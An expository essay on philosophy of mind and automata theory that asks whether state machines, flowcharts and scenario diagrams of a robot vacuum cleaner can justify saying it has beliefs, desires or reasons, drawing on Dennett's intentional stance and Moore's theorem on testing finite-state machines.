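# Can descriptions of a machine's behaviour justify claims about its reasons?

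## What does it mean to say that a machine has reasons?

People often explain what a machine does in the terms they use for one another, saying that a robot wants something, thinks something, or did something on purpose. Engineers describe the same robot with drawings and tables that show which inputs lead to which outputs. Philosophers of mind and action, computer scientists, and researchers in human–robot interaction study how these two kinds of description relate. The main question is whether an engineering description can ever justify an everyday one. The answer depends partly on what a "reason" is, and the word has several meanings that are easy to confuse.

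### A vacuum cleaner and its diagram

Datteri (2026), in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots*, describes a robot vacuum cleaner whose battery light comes on and which then turns towards the kitchen, where its docking station stands. Suppose that the controller of this cleaner has three states. A state machine can then cover its behaviour in a few lines. (A state machine is a description of a system as a set of states, with rules for which input moves it from one to the next and what it outputs.)

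| State | Input | Next state | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Charge falls below a set level | Seeking the dock | Battery light comes on; robot turns towards the kitchen |
| Seeking the dock | Charging contacts touch | Charging | Wheels stop |
| Charging | Battery is full | Cleaning | Battery light goes off; robot leaves the dock |

Real products have a few more states. Home Assistant, a platform for controlling household devices, lists "idle", "paused" and "error" for vacuum cleaners alongside "cleaning", "docked" and "returning to dock". Some technical terms already sound mental. For example, iRobot's *Roomba Open Interface (OI) Specification*, the manual for controlling that company's cleaners by computer, includes a command named "Seek Dock". But an engineer could change that name to "S2" without changing how the robot moves.

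Someone watching from the hallway would more likely say, "It wants to recharge, and it believes the dock is in the kitchen." This observer is taking what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. As Datteri explains, the observer ascribes to the robot a belief that the battery is running down, a belief about where the dock is, and a desire to recharge. Given all three, turning towards the kitchen is the sensible thing to do. None of the three appears in the table. What would have to be true of the robot for the observer's sentence to be true, and not merely convenient?

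### Thought, belief, preference and intention

Philosophers use "attitude" to mean a mental state with content, such as a belief, a preference or an intention. Some everyday words for attitudes imply more than others.

A *thought* is the least demanding. Having the thought that the dock is in the kitchen means representing the dock as being there, whether or not one accepts that it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes the philosopher Fred Dretske's proposal that an organism represents that something is so when it contains a part whose function is to enter a certain state only if that thing is so, and the part is in that state. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that steer them down and away from oxygen-rich surface water, and on Dretske's account the magnets represent the direction of safer water. The cleaner's battery gauge would also count as representing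 something by much the same standard. It is doubtful that this kind of representation should be called "thought", since the ordinary word also covers considering and judging, and a gauge does neither.

*Belief* adds acceptance. To believe something is to take it to be true, even when one isn't thinking about it, and so belief makes error possible. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, a belief is true or false depending on how the world is, whereas a desire is satisfied or not depending on how the world turns out. If somebody has moved the dock to the bedroom, a robot that believes the dock is in the kitchen is mistaken, but a robot that only turns left when a light comes on is not. A belief must also play a wider role in the system than a gauge does. Dretske denied that the bacteria have beliefs because they lack an integrated set of representing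 parts, acquired partly through learning and ready to guide behaviour. The three-state cleaner also lacks such a set.

*Preference* adds a ranking. One can believe that the dock is in the kitchen and that the hall is dirty without caring about either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent rates one thing above another. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a rival definition that would be easy to apply to robots. It defines preferences by choices and drops mental states altogether. By that definition, the cleaner prefers docking to cleaning whenever its charge is low, because it then docks. Most economists did not go that far. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, defends the evaluative definition and calls reducing preference to choice untenable. If Hausman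 is right, the robot's turn toward the dock may be evidence of a preference but cannot itself be one.

Intention also involves commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three forms: intending to do something later, doing one thing with the further intention of doing another, and doing something intentionally. None of these is just the strongest desire. Bratman, in *Two Faces of Intention*, argues that intention can't be reduced to desires and beliefs because people are planners who settle in advance what they will do. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, explains what this would require of a machine. An intention stores the result of deliberation, and the agent sticks to it and takes it into account when making other plans. For example, someone who intends to buy bread today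 can already plan on a sandwich tomorrow.

The state "seeking the dock" has a little of this, because the robot stays in it until the contacts touch, even if it passes a patch of dirt on the way. But the robot did not deliberate before entering that state, and it has no other plans to arrange around it. Followers of the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe would object to the whole approach, because they think that to intend something is to be already embarked on an intentional action, rather than to be in a separate mental state. The robot is certainly on its way to the dock, but even on their view one would still have to show that it is going there intentionally.

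### Three senses of "reason"

Attitudes matter here because people cite them as reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three meanings of "reason".

A *normative* reason favours an act. One normative reason to tax sugary drinks is that the tax will reduce child obesity. A *motivating* reason, less ambiguously called an "operative reason", is the consideration on which somebody in fact acts, rather than one that would merely make the act sensible. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. An *explanatory* reason is any fact that explains why something happened.

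The reasons that favour, motivate and explain an action can differ, as they do for Shakespeare's Othello. Nothing favours his killing Desdemona, who is faithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates him to kill her, and the fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains why he does.

Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, argues that favouring, motivating and explaining are roles a reason can play, not separate kinds of reason, so one fact can fill all three. A drop in temperature can favour bringing in the tulips, be a neighbour's reason for bringing hers in, and explain why the tulips left outside died. Often, however, a fact fills only the explanatory role. That Angie forgot about the party explains why she missed it, but it was not her reason for staying at home. Explanatory reasons also apply to things that do not act for reasons. A rise in pressure, for example, may be the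 reason why there was an explosion.

"The battery was low" explains in the same way as the rise in pressure. The charge fell below the set level, which moved the controller into its next state, and the wheels turned. This is a good explanation, and every part of it is in the table. For the low battery to be the robot's operative reason as well, the robot would have to take it to count in favour of going to the dock. Alvarez describes a motivating reason in those terms, and adds that it serves as a premise in the agent's reasoning, if there was any. The table doesn't describe the robot as reasoning or as taking anything to count in favour of an action. That alone doesn't rule out either, since someone could draw up a similar table for a tired person going to bed. But if the controller consists only of the three states and their rules, nothing in it could take the low battery to count in favour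 of going to the dock.

Suppose the robot's battery is full but a faulty gauge reads low. The robot still turns towards the kitchen. "The battery was low" cannot explain the turn, because it is false, so the explanation has to cite the reading. We explain Othello's act in a similar way, by citing what he believed rather than what was true. The similarity shows that something inside the machine stands in for the state of the battery, but not that the machine treats the reading as a point in favour of anything.

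Philosophers disagree about how much "taking" an operative reason requires. Many hold that anyone who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the act. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons, reply that animals and small children may act for reasons without being able to represent their acts as good. If the second group is right, acting for a reason doesn't require explicit judgement, and a more elaborate robot might be capable of it.

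In the normative sense, a low battery favours docking from the owner's point of view, because the owner wants clean floors tomorrow. On one family of theories, a fact is a reason for you to act when it helps to explain why the act would get you something you desire. On these theories, the low battery can be a reason for the robot itself to dock only if the robot has desires.

### From a drawing to a reason

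Suppose we have only a scenario diagram, which shows who does what, and in what order, in one or more possible runs. We would need four separate inferences to get from the diagram to the claim that the robot cleaner turned *because* it wanted to recharge, where this is the robot's own reason.

1. **From recorded runs to the full policy.** A trace is a record of one run, listing what the machine sensed and did at each step. A policy is the complete rule for what it would do after every possible history of inputs, including those never observed. Say the owner has traces from thirty evenings, and on each of them the robot set off from the same spot in the hall with the dock in the kitchen. The traces fit a robot that heads for the dock. They fit equally well a robot that heads for the kitchen whatever is in it, and one that makes a quarter-turn to the left when the light comes on. Moving the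 dock would help to tell them apart, but there are always further changes that nobody has tried. An accurate state machine goes beyond the traces, because its rules also apply to runs that have not happened.

2. **From the policy to beliefs and goals.** Attitudes produce behaviour only in combination. A person who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off water and does not want to get wet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on belief. An observer can therefore offset a change in one attitude by a change in another. Datteri gives an instance with the vacuum cleaner. Suppose it wants to recharge, believes that the dock is in the kitchen, and turns the opposite way. That looks irrational, until the observer credits it with a further belief that there is a more powerful dock in the dining room. Nothing in the turn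 itself forbids the addition.

3. **From the policy to the mechanism.** Two cleaners could behave alike in every possible situation although one works out its route from an internal map and the other looks up each movement in an enormous stored list. Whether this matters divides philosophers. The encyclopedia's entry on belief imagines Rudolfo, an alien who steps out of a spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, with entirely normal behaviour and unknown insides. Dispositionalists, for whom believing is a matter of how one is disposed to behave, would say that Rudolfo believes a field goal is worth three points. Representationalists make belief depend on having the right internal representations, so for them the behaviour is evidence and the question stays open.

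4. **From the attitudes an agent has to the one it acted on.** Here the philosophers' own example happens to involve vacuuming. A person may have two reasons to hoover early in the morning, that there will be no time later and that it will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and yet act on only one of them. Donald Davidson built an influential argument about causes on cases of this kind. A fancier robot could be in a similar position if it had the goal of recharging and also the goal of emptying its dust container at the same dock. Both goals fit the turn towards the kitchen, and a record of the turn would be the same whichever of them produced it.

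The second and third inferences both start from the policy, so the four do not form a single sequence. A dispositionalist will think the third unnecessary for belief. Not every everyday remark depends on all four. "It wants to recharge" attributes a desire but leaves open whether the robot is acting on it, whereas "It turned because it wanted to recharge", taken as a statement of the robot's own reason, implies that the robot acted on that desire.

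### Why the answer matters

Blame after an accident depends heavily on which kind of reason was involved. Bridewell points out that the law distinguishes between harm planned in advance, harm intended only in the moment, and negligence, where nobody intended the harm. Suppose the cleaning robot trips a visitor as it crosses the hall. If the low battery was only an explanatory reason, then questions about planning and carelessness are about the people who chose the charge level at which the robot stops cleaning and put the dock on the far side of a busy hall. Asking whether the machine meant any harm makes sense only if it can have intentions, and we could not tell that from a trace of the collision.

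Predicting what a machine will do requires less than showing that it has reasons, because the prediction can be correct whether or not the machine believes anything. If a robot's battery light comes on and its owner remembers leaving a bin in front of the dock, the owner will move the bin, expecting the robot to go there. Datteri uses this example to show how much people's dealings with robots depend on what they expect the robots to do. Bridewell makes a similar point about AlphaGo, the program that played the Go champion Lee Se-dol. Lee could predict its moves only by asking what a rational opponent would do, even though nothing in the program's structure corresponded to a belief or a desire.

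Still, the choice of reading affects what an observer expects next. Datteri compares two observers. One assumes that the robot will do whatever is most rational. The other assumes only that it follows a fixed rule, by which a robot that wants to recharge and believes the dock is in a certain room turns towards that room. Both expect the turn. If the bin stays where it is, the first observer has grounds to expect the robot to look for a way round it, while the second has no grounds to expect anything in particular after the turn.

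Loose use of these words would do the most harm in discussions of the moral standing of machines, meaning whether they count for anything in their own right. Some moral philosophers hold that only the satisfaction of preferences is valuable in itself. If preference is defined by choice, as Samuelson defined it, this view implies that a vacuum cleaner that cannot reach its dock has suffered a setback that matters morally. Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. One way to avoid it is to restrict which preferences count, since few philosophers think that satisfying just any preference makes a life go better. Another is to insist that a preference is an evaluation. In that case, the table of states and inputs gives no sign that the cleaner has preferences, and no record of a machine's choices, however long, would by itself establish that it has preferences to respect.

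## What do scenario diagrams, flowcharts and state machines record?

Besides tables like the three-row one for the cleaner, engineers draw sequence charts, flowcharts, state-transition diagrams and behaviour trees, which cover different amounts of what a robot does. What we can infer from a drawing depends on its type and on whether it summarises what somebody saw, specifies what the robot should do, or depicts the program that is running.

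### Four ways to draw one robot

A *sequence chart*, a common type of scenario diagram, gives each participant a vertical line and each message an arrow from the sender's line to the receiver's. Uchitel, Kramer and Magee (2001), in *Detecting Implied Scenarios in MSCs Using LTSA*, explain that events further down a line happen later. A chart for the cleaner might have lines for the battery gauge, the controller, the wheels and the dock. An arrow marked "charge low" would run from the gauge to the controller, a lower one marked "turn left" from the controller to the wheels, and the lowest, marked "contacts touching", from the dock to the controller.

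A scenario diagram shows all the participants, but only in one run, and it may not settle the full order of events even in that run. Its only rules about order are that events follow the sequence along each participant's line and that no message is received before it is sent. In Uchitel and colleagues' steam-boiler example, a sensor sends a pressure reading to a database and a control unit sends a command to an actuator, and the diagrams allow either message to come first. An ordinary scenario diagram also leaves open whether the run it shows must happen or merely can.

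A *flowchart* has boxes for steps and diamonds for questions. The cleaner's flowchart might begin with a box for "clean for one minute", then a diamond for "is the charge low?". The "no" arrow leads back to the box and the "yes" arrow leads to "head for the dock". Because every diamond has at least two exits, one flowchart covers many runs. But it shows a single procedure, the controller's, so the gauge and the dock appear only as answers to the questions in the diamonds.

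A *state-transition diagram* is the table from the previous section redrawn with circles for states and arrows for the transitions between them. *Plausible Logic Facilitates Engineering the Behaviour of Autonomous Robots* (Billington, Estivill-Castro and colleagues, 2010) treats a state as something that lasts and a transition as instantaneous. So a circle stands for a condition the robot stays in until some input triggers a transition, whereas a box in a flowchart stands for the next thing to do.

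"Behaviour tree" has two meanings. Billington and colleagues use it for a state diagram laid out as a hierarchy. The designer puts one state at the top, the states it leads to underneath, and so on down. Where a branch returns to a state already drawn, the designer adds a copy of that state instead of an arrow back. The cleaner's tree would be a single column of cleaning, seeking the dock, charging, and a copy of cleaning. In video games and much of robotics, a behaviour tree is a control program that the computer runs through from the top many times a second, trying the branches in order of priority. In the cleaner's program, "if the charge is low, go to the dock" would come before "clean".

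### The Moore machine

The mathematician Edward Moore studied an exact version of the state machine in 1956, and it now carries his name. Giantamidis and Tripakis (2016), in *Learning Moore Machines from Input-Output Traces*, define it as a list of six things, (*I*, *O*, *Q*, *q*₀, *δ*, *λ*). For the cleaner they are:

- *I*, a finite set of inputs: "low", "contact" and "full".
- *O*, a finite set of outputs: "light off, cleaning", "light on, driving to the dock" and "light on, standing still".
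- *Q*, a finite set of states: Cleaning, Seeking and Charging.
- *q*₀, the initial state: Cleaning.
- *δ*: *Q* × *I* → *Q*, the transition function, which gives the next state for each state and input. Here *δ*(Cleaning, low) = Seeking, *δ*(Seeking, contact) = Charging and *δ*(Charging, full) = Cleaning. Every other pair leaves the state as it was.
- *λ*: *Q* → *O*, the output function, which gives each state one output.

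In the closely related Mealy machine, the output depends on the input as well as the state. The earlier table was closer to this form, since it listed outputs beside transitions. The choice makes little difference, because either model can describe any system the other can, as Chang (1963) notes in *Automata and Sequential Machines, A Survey*.

A trace of a Moore machine is a sequence of inputs *x*₁ … *x*ₙ together with a sequence of outputs *y*₀ … *y*ₙ. There is one more output than inputs because the machine produces *y*₀ before any input arrives. A machine is consistent with a trace if it would produce those outputs when given those inputs. Two machines are equivalent if they produce the same outputs for *every* possible sequence of inputs, that is, if they have the same policy.

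### Three uses of one drawing

If we don't know where the cleaner's state diagram came from, it could be a summary of observations. Giantamidis and Tripakis wrote algorithms that build a Moore machine from traces alone. Their best one arranges the traces as a branching tree, then merges states wherever this doesn't contradict the traces. If the cleaner's diagram was made this way and the robot later behaves differently, the diagram was wrong.

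The diagram could also be a specification that a designer drew before the robot existed. If the robot then does something else, the fault is in the robot. Specifications vary in what they specify. Uchitel and colleagues had earlier read sequence charts as instructions for designing each component, but in their 2001 report they treated the charts only as a description of how the whole system should behave, which leaves the design open.

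A diagram can also show the program that the machine runs. Billington and colleagues built a tool that turned state diagrams into working code for robots such as Sony's Aibo dog. They could change a robot's behaviour while it was running by sending it a new transition table over a wireless link. In *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots*, Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson (2017) recommend displaying the robot's plan so that each element blinks when the program calls it. A developer could then pick one element and trace which sensor reading triggered it.

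A state diagram supports the explanation that the cleaner turned because its controller had moved into the seeking state only if the diagram depicts the running program. An observer could draw the same diagram to summarise the robot's behaviour and use it to predict the same turn, but it would not be evidence that anything inside the robot corresponds to the circles.

### Two cleaners with one record

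Summaries have a further weakness, even when they describe very simple robots. Two cleaning robots, for example, might check their batteries only when they finish a room. Each robot's controller then receives the input "fine" or "low" and outputs "clean" or "dock".

Machine A has two states, Cleaning and Docking. A battery reading of "fine" keeps it in Cleaning, and a reading of "low" moves it to Docking.

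Machine B docks after three rooms. It has four states, one for each room and one for Docking, and either input moves it to the next state. The battery report reaches B's controller but doesn't affect which state comes next. Both machines stay in Docking once they get there, whatever the later inputs.

The owner has recorded thirty evenings, and on every one of them the battery happened to run low in the third room.

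| Battery reports, room by room | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine, fine, low (all thirty evenings) | Clean, clean, clean, dock | Clean, clean, clean, dock |
| Low | Clean, dock | Clean, clean |
| Fine, fine, fine | Clean, clean, clean, clean | Clean, clean, clean, dock |

The second row gives the shortest run that distinguishes A from B. If an old battery runs low in the first room, A goes to the dock and B starts on the second room. A new battery that lasts beyond the third room would also distinguish them. Another thirty evenings like the first thirty would not.

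"It goes to the dock because its battery is low" is true of A but false of B, which would have docked with a full battery. It is false of B even if "because" refers only to a cause, as when a rise in pressure explains an explosion. An observer who adds that the robot *wants* to recharge is therefore already wrong about why B docks, whether or not robots have minds, and can't detect the mistake from the recorded evenings.

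Most people would still bet on A, which is sensible because it is the smaller machine and a manufacturer has an obvious motive for building it. Both reasons come from outside the recorded runs. Engineers who generate state machines from scenarios also have to add information that the scenarios don't contain. The method in *Synthesizing Finite-state Protocols from Scenarios and Requirements* (2014) takes only a skeleton of each machine from the scenarios, then searches for a way to complete it that meets requirements the engineers have stated separately. A requirement never to start a new room on a low battery would rule out B. The purpose this adds to the description is the engineers' own, since the requirement expresses what they want from the robot.

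### What no finite experiment can settle

Recording more varied evenings would let the owner distinguish A from B, but not A from every possible rival. Moore proved in 1956 that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are other machines that would have given the same results but that some further experiment would distinguish from the original. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) quotes the theorem and Moore's gloss that no experiment will ever suffice to identify a "completely unknown machine". The theorem also covers what Moore called multiple experiments, in which the tester can reset the machine or has several copies of it.

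Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give the idea of the proof in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*. If the longest test has *N* inputs, another machine can behave exactly like the original for the first *N* inputs, differ after that, and still pass every test. A rival machine can also differ sooner, on a sequence that no test includes. Moore used the example of a combination lock, which gives its special response only to one exact sequence of inputs. Similarly, a cleaner could behave like A on all evenings except those on which the reports follow a particular pattern that nobody has tried.

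Fields points out that observations can show that a machine has *at least* a certain number of states, because it has responded differently to the same input, but not that it has no more. Fields adds that the theorem rules out using Occam's razor to conclude that the states seen so far are all the states there are. The simplest machine that fits the observations is still a reasonable working hypothesis, which further runs can refute.

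Learning from traces can still succeed. Giantamidis and Tripakis prove that their best algorithm will find a machine equivalent to the true one once it has a rich enough set of traces. But nobody can tell from the traces alone that they are rich enough.

If the number of states has a known limit, however, and the inputs and outputs are fixed, only finitely many machines are possible, apart from differences in the names of states. According to Chang, Moore showed that if two machines with *n* states each can be told apart at all, 2*n* − 1 inputs are enough to do it, which is seven inputs for machines with four states.

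Engineers have turned this into a practical procedure, the W-method, which Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) describe in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*. The tester starts from a specification and collects input sequences that reach each of its states, and others that tell those states apart. Each test is a sequence that reaches a state, then at most one arbitrary input, then a sequence that checks whether the machine is now in the state it should be in. If the machine passes every test and has no more states than the specification, it matches the specification on all of the infinitely many possible input sequences. To allow for *k* extra states, the tester uses up to *k* + 1 arbitrary inputs instead of one.

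If machine A is the specification, the tester can identify a state from what the robot is doing, because A's two states have different outputs. If the robot has at most two states, three runs are enough: "fine", "low, fine" and "low, low". A robot that passes them must have A's policy. If the robot might have four states, as B has, the tester needs twelve runs. Each extra state doubles the number, so a robot that might have ten more states than A needs 3,072.

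The result therefore depends on where the limit comes from. Vaandrager and Melse point out that a tester who can't look inside usually has no sensible way to set a small limit, since every yes-or-no variable in the software can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that any extra states lie within a few inputs of the states the tester already knows how to reach. This lets the same tests cover far larger machines, but it is still an assumption about the inside of the robot, and the robot's behaviour can't confirm it.

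### Different states, same behaviour

We could know a machine's complete policy and still not know its states. For example, we could split machine A's Cleaning state into two, Cleaning-odd and Cleaning-even. "Fine" moves the controller from either state to the other, "low" moves it from either to Docking, and the output in both is "clean". The new machine's state records whether it has cleaned an odd or an even number of rooms, but this never affects its output. No run of any length could distinguish it from A.

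Chang explains that if every state of a machine can be reached from every other, the machine has a reduced form, which produces the same behaviour with the fewest possible states and is unique except for the states' names. The three-state cleaner meets this condition because its states form a loop, but Machine A does not, because it never leaves Docking. An ideal tester could therefore work out the three-state cleaner's reduced form from its behaviour, but not whether the actual controller has that form or contains extra states that don't affect behaviour, like the odd and even ones. A dispositionalist would say that this difference cannot affect what the machine believes.

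### Runs that nobody drew

The reverse problem arises when engineers start with scenario diagrams and build a machine to match. The finished system may do things that none of the diagrams show. Alur, Etessami and Yannakakis, in *Inference of Message Sequence Charts*, give the example of a nuclear plant where a database holds the daily amounts of uranium and nitric acid, which must stay equal. One client program adds one unit to each amount, and another doubles each. The designers draw two charts. In the first, both additions come before both doublings, so amounts that start at 1 end at 4. In the second, both doublings come first, and the amounts end at 3.

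Now suppose the uranium entry receives the addition first and the acid entry receives the doubling first. The plant ends up with 4 units of uranium and 3 of acid. Neither chart shows this run. But each client and each entry acts only on its own messages, and the messages it sends and receives match one of the two charts. Any set of separate components that can produce both charted runs can therefore also produce this one. Software engineers call such a run an *implied scenario*.

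The same can happen in a household. *Implied Scenarios*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes an alarm that a subscriber may confirm in one diagram and the sensor may stop in another. The cleaner could take the sensor's place. In one chart, it gets stuck on a rug and sends "stuck" to the owner's phone, and the owner replies "wait there". In the other, it sends "stuck", works itself free and sends "all clear". Together, the charts allow "wait there" and "all clear" to cross. The cleaner might then stop in the middle of an empty floor, and a visitor might well wonder why.

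Uchitel and colleagues note that an implied scenario may be acceptable behaviour that the designers overlooked, or behaviour that they need to prevent. Either way, a set of sequence charts does not list everything the system will do. It is also an unreliable guide to purposes, because a run can follow from the design without anybody intending it.

### What a label adds

The discussion so far has not depended on the names of the states, but those names strongly affect how people read a diagram. McDermott, an AI researcher writing for colleagues, complained about this in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). Paine (2009) explains that McDermott worried the field would lose its credibility through sloppy thinking.

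One of McDermott's targets was the habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities they were supposed to have. A programmer who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what needs to be shown, and will probably be the first person misled by the name. McDermott suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead, and then seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it carried out some part of understanding. He called such names "wishful mnemonics", a phrase the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later took up. *wishful mnemonics* (2023), a short note, quotes the passage.

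If the cleaner's engineer had named the seeking state "wants to charge", we could apply the remedy by renaming it "S2". We would lose no evidence about what the robot will do, because the new name wouldn't change its movements, just as renaming the "Seek Dock" command wouldn't. David Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* uses only numbered names like this one to describe simple automata without inputs or outputs. It describes such an automaton as a set of states *S*₁ to *S*ₙ and rules for which state follows which.

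Renaming the state does remove some useful evidence. The old name, "wants to charge", showed what the engineer intended the state for, though not what the robot wants. If the robot in S2 drives out onto the balcony, the old name helps a repairer see that something has gone wrong.

The names of the inputs and outputs do tie the table to a particular machine. If we also replace "low", "contact" and "full" with *i*₁, *i*₂ and *i*₃, and rename the outputs in the same way, the table fits a car-park barrier just as well. Taking a ticket starts the barrier rising, a switch at the top stops it, and the car passing through brings it down. "Low" belongs in the cleaner's table because a wire runs from the battery gauge to the controller, but the label "wants to charge" has no such connection to a want.

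McDermott's complaint holds the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", which leaves room for the good reply that a state's role can justify its label. Suppose a stranger receives the table with the state called only "S2" but the inputs and outputs properly named. The controller enters S2 when the charge is low, the robot then drives to the dock, and the controller leaves S2 when the contacts touch. The stranger could work out unaided that "seeking the dock" is a fair name. A name justified in this way summarises the transitions but adds no evidence to them.

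Some of Billington and colleagues' robots play football, and one condition for changing state is that, in the current camera frame, "vision believes there is no ball". The camera may have missed the ball for an instant, and the robots' logic can weigh this report against conflicting ones from other sensors and modules. "Believes" correctly conveys that the report can be false and that the rest of the system can overrule it. "Reports" would convey this equally well, so the condition justifies that part of the meaning of "believes" and perhaps no more.

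"Wants to charge" is harder to justify than "seeking the dock". An engineer could write the first label on machine B's Docking state, and it would fit all thirty recorded evenings. One evening with a new battery would show that the label was wrong, because B would go to the dock with plenty of charge left. On machine A, the same label would fit that evening and the one with the old battery, but so would "docks when the battery is low", which doesn't mention wanting.

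## What does Dennett's intentional stance allow us to say about a machine?

We would expect the same movements from machine A whether we said it "wants to charge" or "docks when the battery is low". From 1971 onwards, Daniel Dennett argued that a system has beliefs and wants if describing it in those terms predicts its behaviour well enough. If he is right, we can infer a claim about attitudes from a description of behaviour with little further argument.

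### Three ways to predict a robot

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, describes three ways to predict the moves of a chess-playing computer.

When we take the *physical stance*, we predict what a system will do from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work for the chess computer in principle, but nobody could do the calculation. We mostly use the physical stance for breakdowns, as when we predict that a computer won't run because it isn't plugged in.

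From the *design stance*, we ignore what the system is made of and predict its behaviour from what its makers built it to do, assuming that each part will work as designed. We can describe a design at different levels of detail. One description of the chess computer may list its transistors and switches, while another may list the parts that generate strategies and test their consequences.

From the *intentional stance*, we also assume that the design is good. We work out which move would be most rational, given the computer's goals and information, and expect the computer to make it.

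The intentional stance requires more assumptions than the design stance, so its predictions can fail in more ways. Predictions from either stance fail if the machine breaks, but those from the intentional stance also fail if the machine works as its designers intended but they designed it badly.

State machines and flowcharts belong to the design stance, provided we know what their parts do. Dennett notes that some diagrams are not designs in his sense, because they carry no information about the functions of what they show. A sequence chart of a single run may be one of these. It can record that "turn left" followed "charge low" without giving us grounds to expect that sequence again.

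### The strategy applied to the cleaner

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) sets out the intentional strategy in four steps. The observer first decides to treat the cleaner as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its location and purpose. Dennett's working rule is to include every truth that is relevant to the system's interests and that its experience has made available. The cleaner has a battery gauge and set out from the dock this morning, so it believes that its charge is low and that the dock is in the kitchen. It has no beliefs about the colour of the kitchen walls, which it can't detect and which makes no difference to it.

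The observer then works out the desires the cleaner ought to have. For people, the standard list includes survival, food and comfort. The cleaner's purpose suggests a desire for clean floors, and for a charged battery as a means to them. Finally, the observer asks what an agent with these beliefs and desires ought to do. The answer is to go to the kitchen, so the observer predicts that the cleaner will go there.

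False beliefs need a special explanation, which relies mostly on true beliefs. If the owner moves the dock from the kitchen to the bedroom while the cleaner is in the hall, we can say the cleaner still believes the dock is in the kitchen, because it was there this morning and the cleaner has had no chance to find out that it was moved.

When we attribute beliefs and desires to something, we choose each partly to suit the other. Dennett acknowledged this circularity in 1971, but he thought three things constrain the attributions: what a creature needs for survival, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption of good design, which for living things rests on natural selection. A vacuum cleaner has no survival needs, so its observer has to rely more on the regularities and on the manufacturer's competence.

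### When a bin blocks the dock

Suppose that the battery runs low while a bin is standing in front of the dock.

| Stance | What the observer uses | What the observer expects |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The bin's weight, the grip of the wheels, the remaining charge | The bin slides or the wheels slip, and the robot stops when the battery is empty |
| Design | The three-state table | The robot stays in "seeking the dock" with its light on, because the charging contacts never touch |
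| Intentional | A desire to recharge, and beliefs about the dock and the bin | The robot looks for a way round the bin |

For the three-state cleaner, the third expectation is wrong. Its table has no input for obstacles, so the controller can't start a detour. The observer can still say the robot has the desire by adding that it doesn't know about the bin, but only after seeing the robot fail or reading the table. A cleaner with a map and a bump sensor might well go round the bin, and its owner could then predict the detour without seeing the program.

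When the stances give conflicting predictions, Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, trusts the physical stance over the design stance, and the design stance over the intentional stance. The more reliable predictions require far more calculation. In 1971 he treated the choice between stances as practical. Someone playing against a chess computer takes the intentional stance, someone redesigning it takes the design stance, and someone repairing it takes the physical stance. One person can switch between all three without inconsistency.

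### Lecterns, Martians and thermostats

In the same paper, Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He added that a system could meet this definition without really having beliefs and desires. Ten years later he had dropped this caution, and called any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". A 2009 version of his definition, which the philosopher Christian List quotes in *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), covers anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance".

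Dennett's word "usefully" excludes the lectern in his lecture room. We could predict that the lectern will stay put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. The prediction comes true, but we already knew what the lectern would do and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. "Voluminously" means that the stance must yield many useful predictions, which it can't do for a machine with a very small repertoire.

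The three-state cleaner falls between the lectern and the chess computer. An owner who has never read the manual can use the stance to predict that the robot will head for the dock tonight, but an engineer who has its state table gains nothing from the stance. Dennett thinks it would be intolerable to conclude that the robot has beliefs for the owner but not for the engineer. He argues that we can choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it would work if we did is an objective fact.

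The philosopher Robert Nozick had raised a harder version of this worry. He imagined Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They don't need to attribute beliefs to us, just as an engineer doesn't need to attribute beliefs to a thermostat. The example raises the question of whether we have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers.

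Dennett answers that the Martians would be missing a real pattern. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But they could do this without seeing that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and affected the market in the same way.

Dennett also imagines a prediction contest in which a human and a Martian overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone. The caller says he is bringing the boss home within the hour, and she asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. Both predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian has to calculate the entire journey, including how the car brakes at a junction five miles away. The human's success would look like magic to the Martian.

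This argument is weaker for the cleaner than for the stockbroker. The Martians would also fail to notice that countless different wheel movements all count as heading for the dock, but the engineer's table already captures that pattern in one row. The Martian example shows that a purely physical description can miss a real pattern, but we would need a further argument to show that a flowchart misses one.

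Dennett counts the thermostat as an intentional system, though a minimal one. We might credit it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on. But it has no concept of a room or a boiler. If we connected the same device to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the train's speed. The cleaner's table had the same weakness, since with neutral names it also fitted a car-park barrier.

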